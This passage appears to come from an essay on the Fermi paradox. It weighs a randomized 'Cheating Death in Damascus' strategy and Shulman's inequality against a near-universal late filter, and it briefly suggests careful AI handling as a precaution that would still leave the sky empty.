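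Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest choosing our strategy at random. They argue that a filter that stops every civilization must catch even those trying to avoid it, and that a random choice might take us off the path that leads to it. They acknowledge that other civilizations could have had the same idea, and that acting randomly might even be what destroyed them, so they propose a "meta-random" strategy. Shulman's inequality applies to that as well. If every civilization picked one of a thousand strategies at random and only one worked, one in a thousand would expand, which is a thousand times too many for a filter that lets through one in a million. So randomness can help us a lot only if hardly any other civilizations have tried it.

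Shulman's argument is sound, but it applies only if there is a near-universal late filter. Someone who gives such a filter a 5% chance should value a sensible precaution at about 95% of what it would be worth without the argument, because in the other 95% of cases there is no large group of earlier civilizations that tried it and failed.

The inequality also limits only how often a precaution leads to expansion. A precaution could be very common and save nearly every civilization that adopts it without violating the inequality, if the survivors stay on their home planets. Careful handling of AI might be such a precaution. It could turn many quiet AI failures into contented civilizations that never leave their planets, and we would see the same empty sky.
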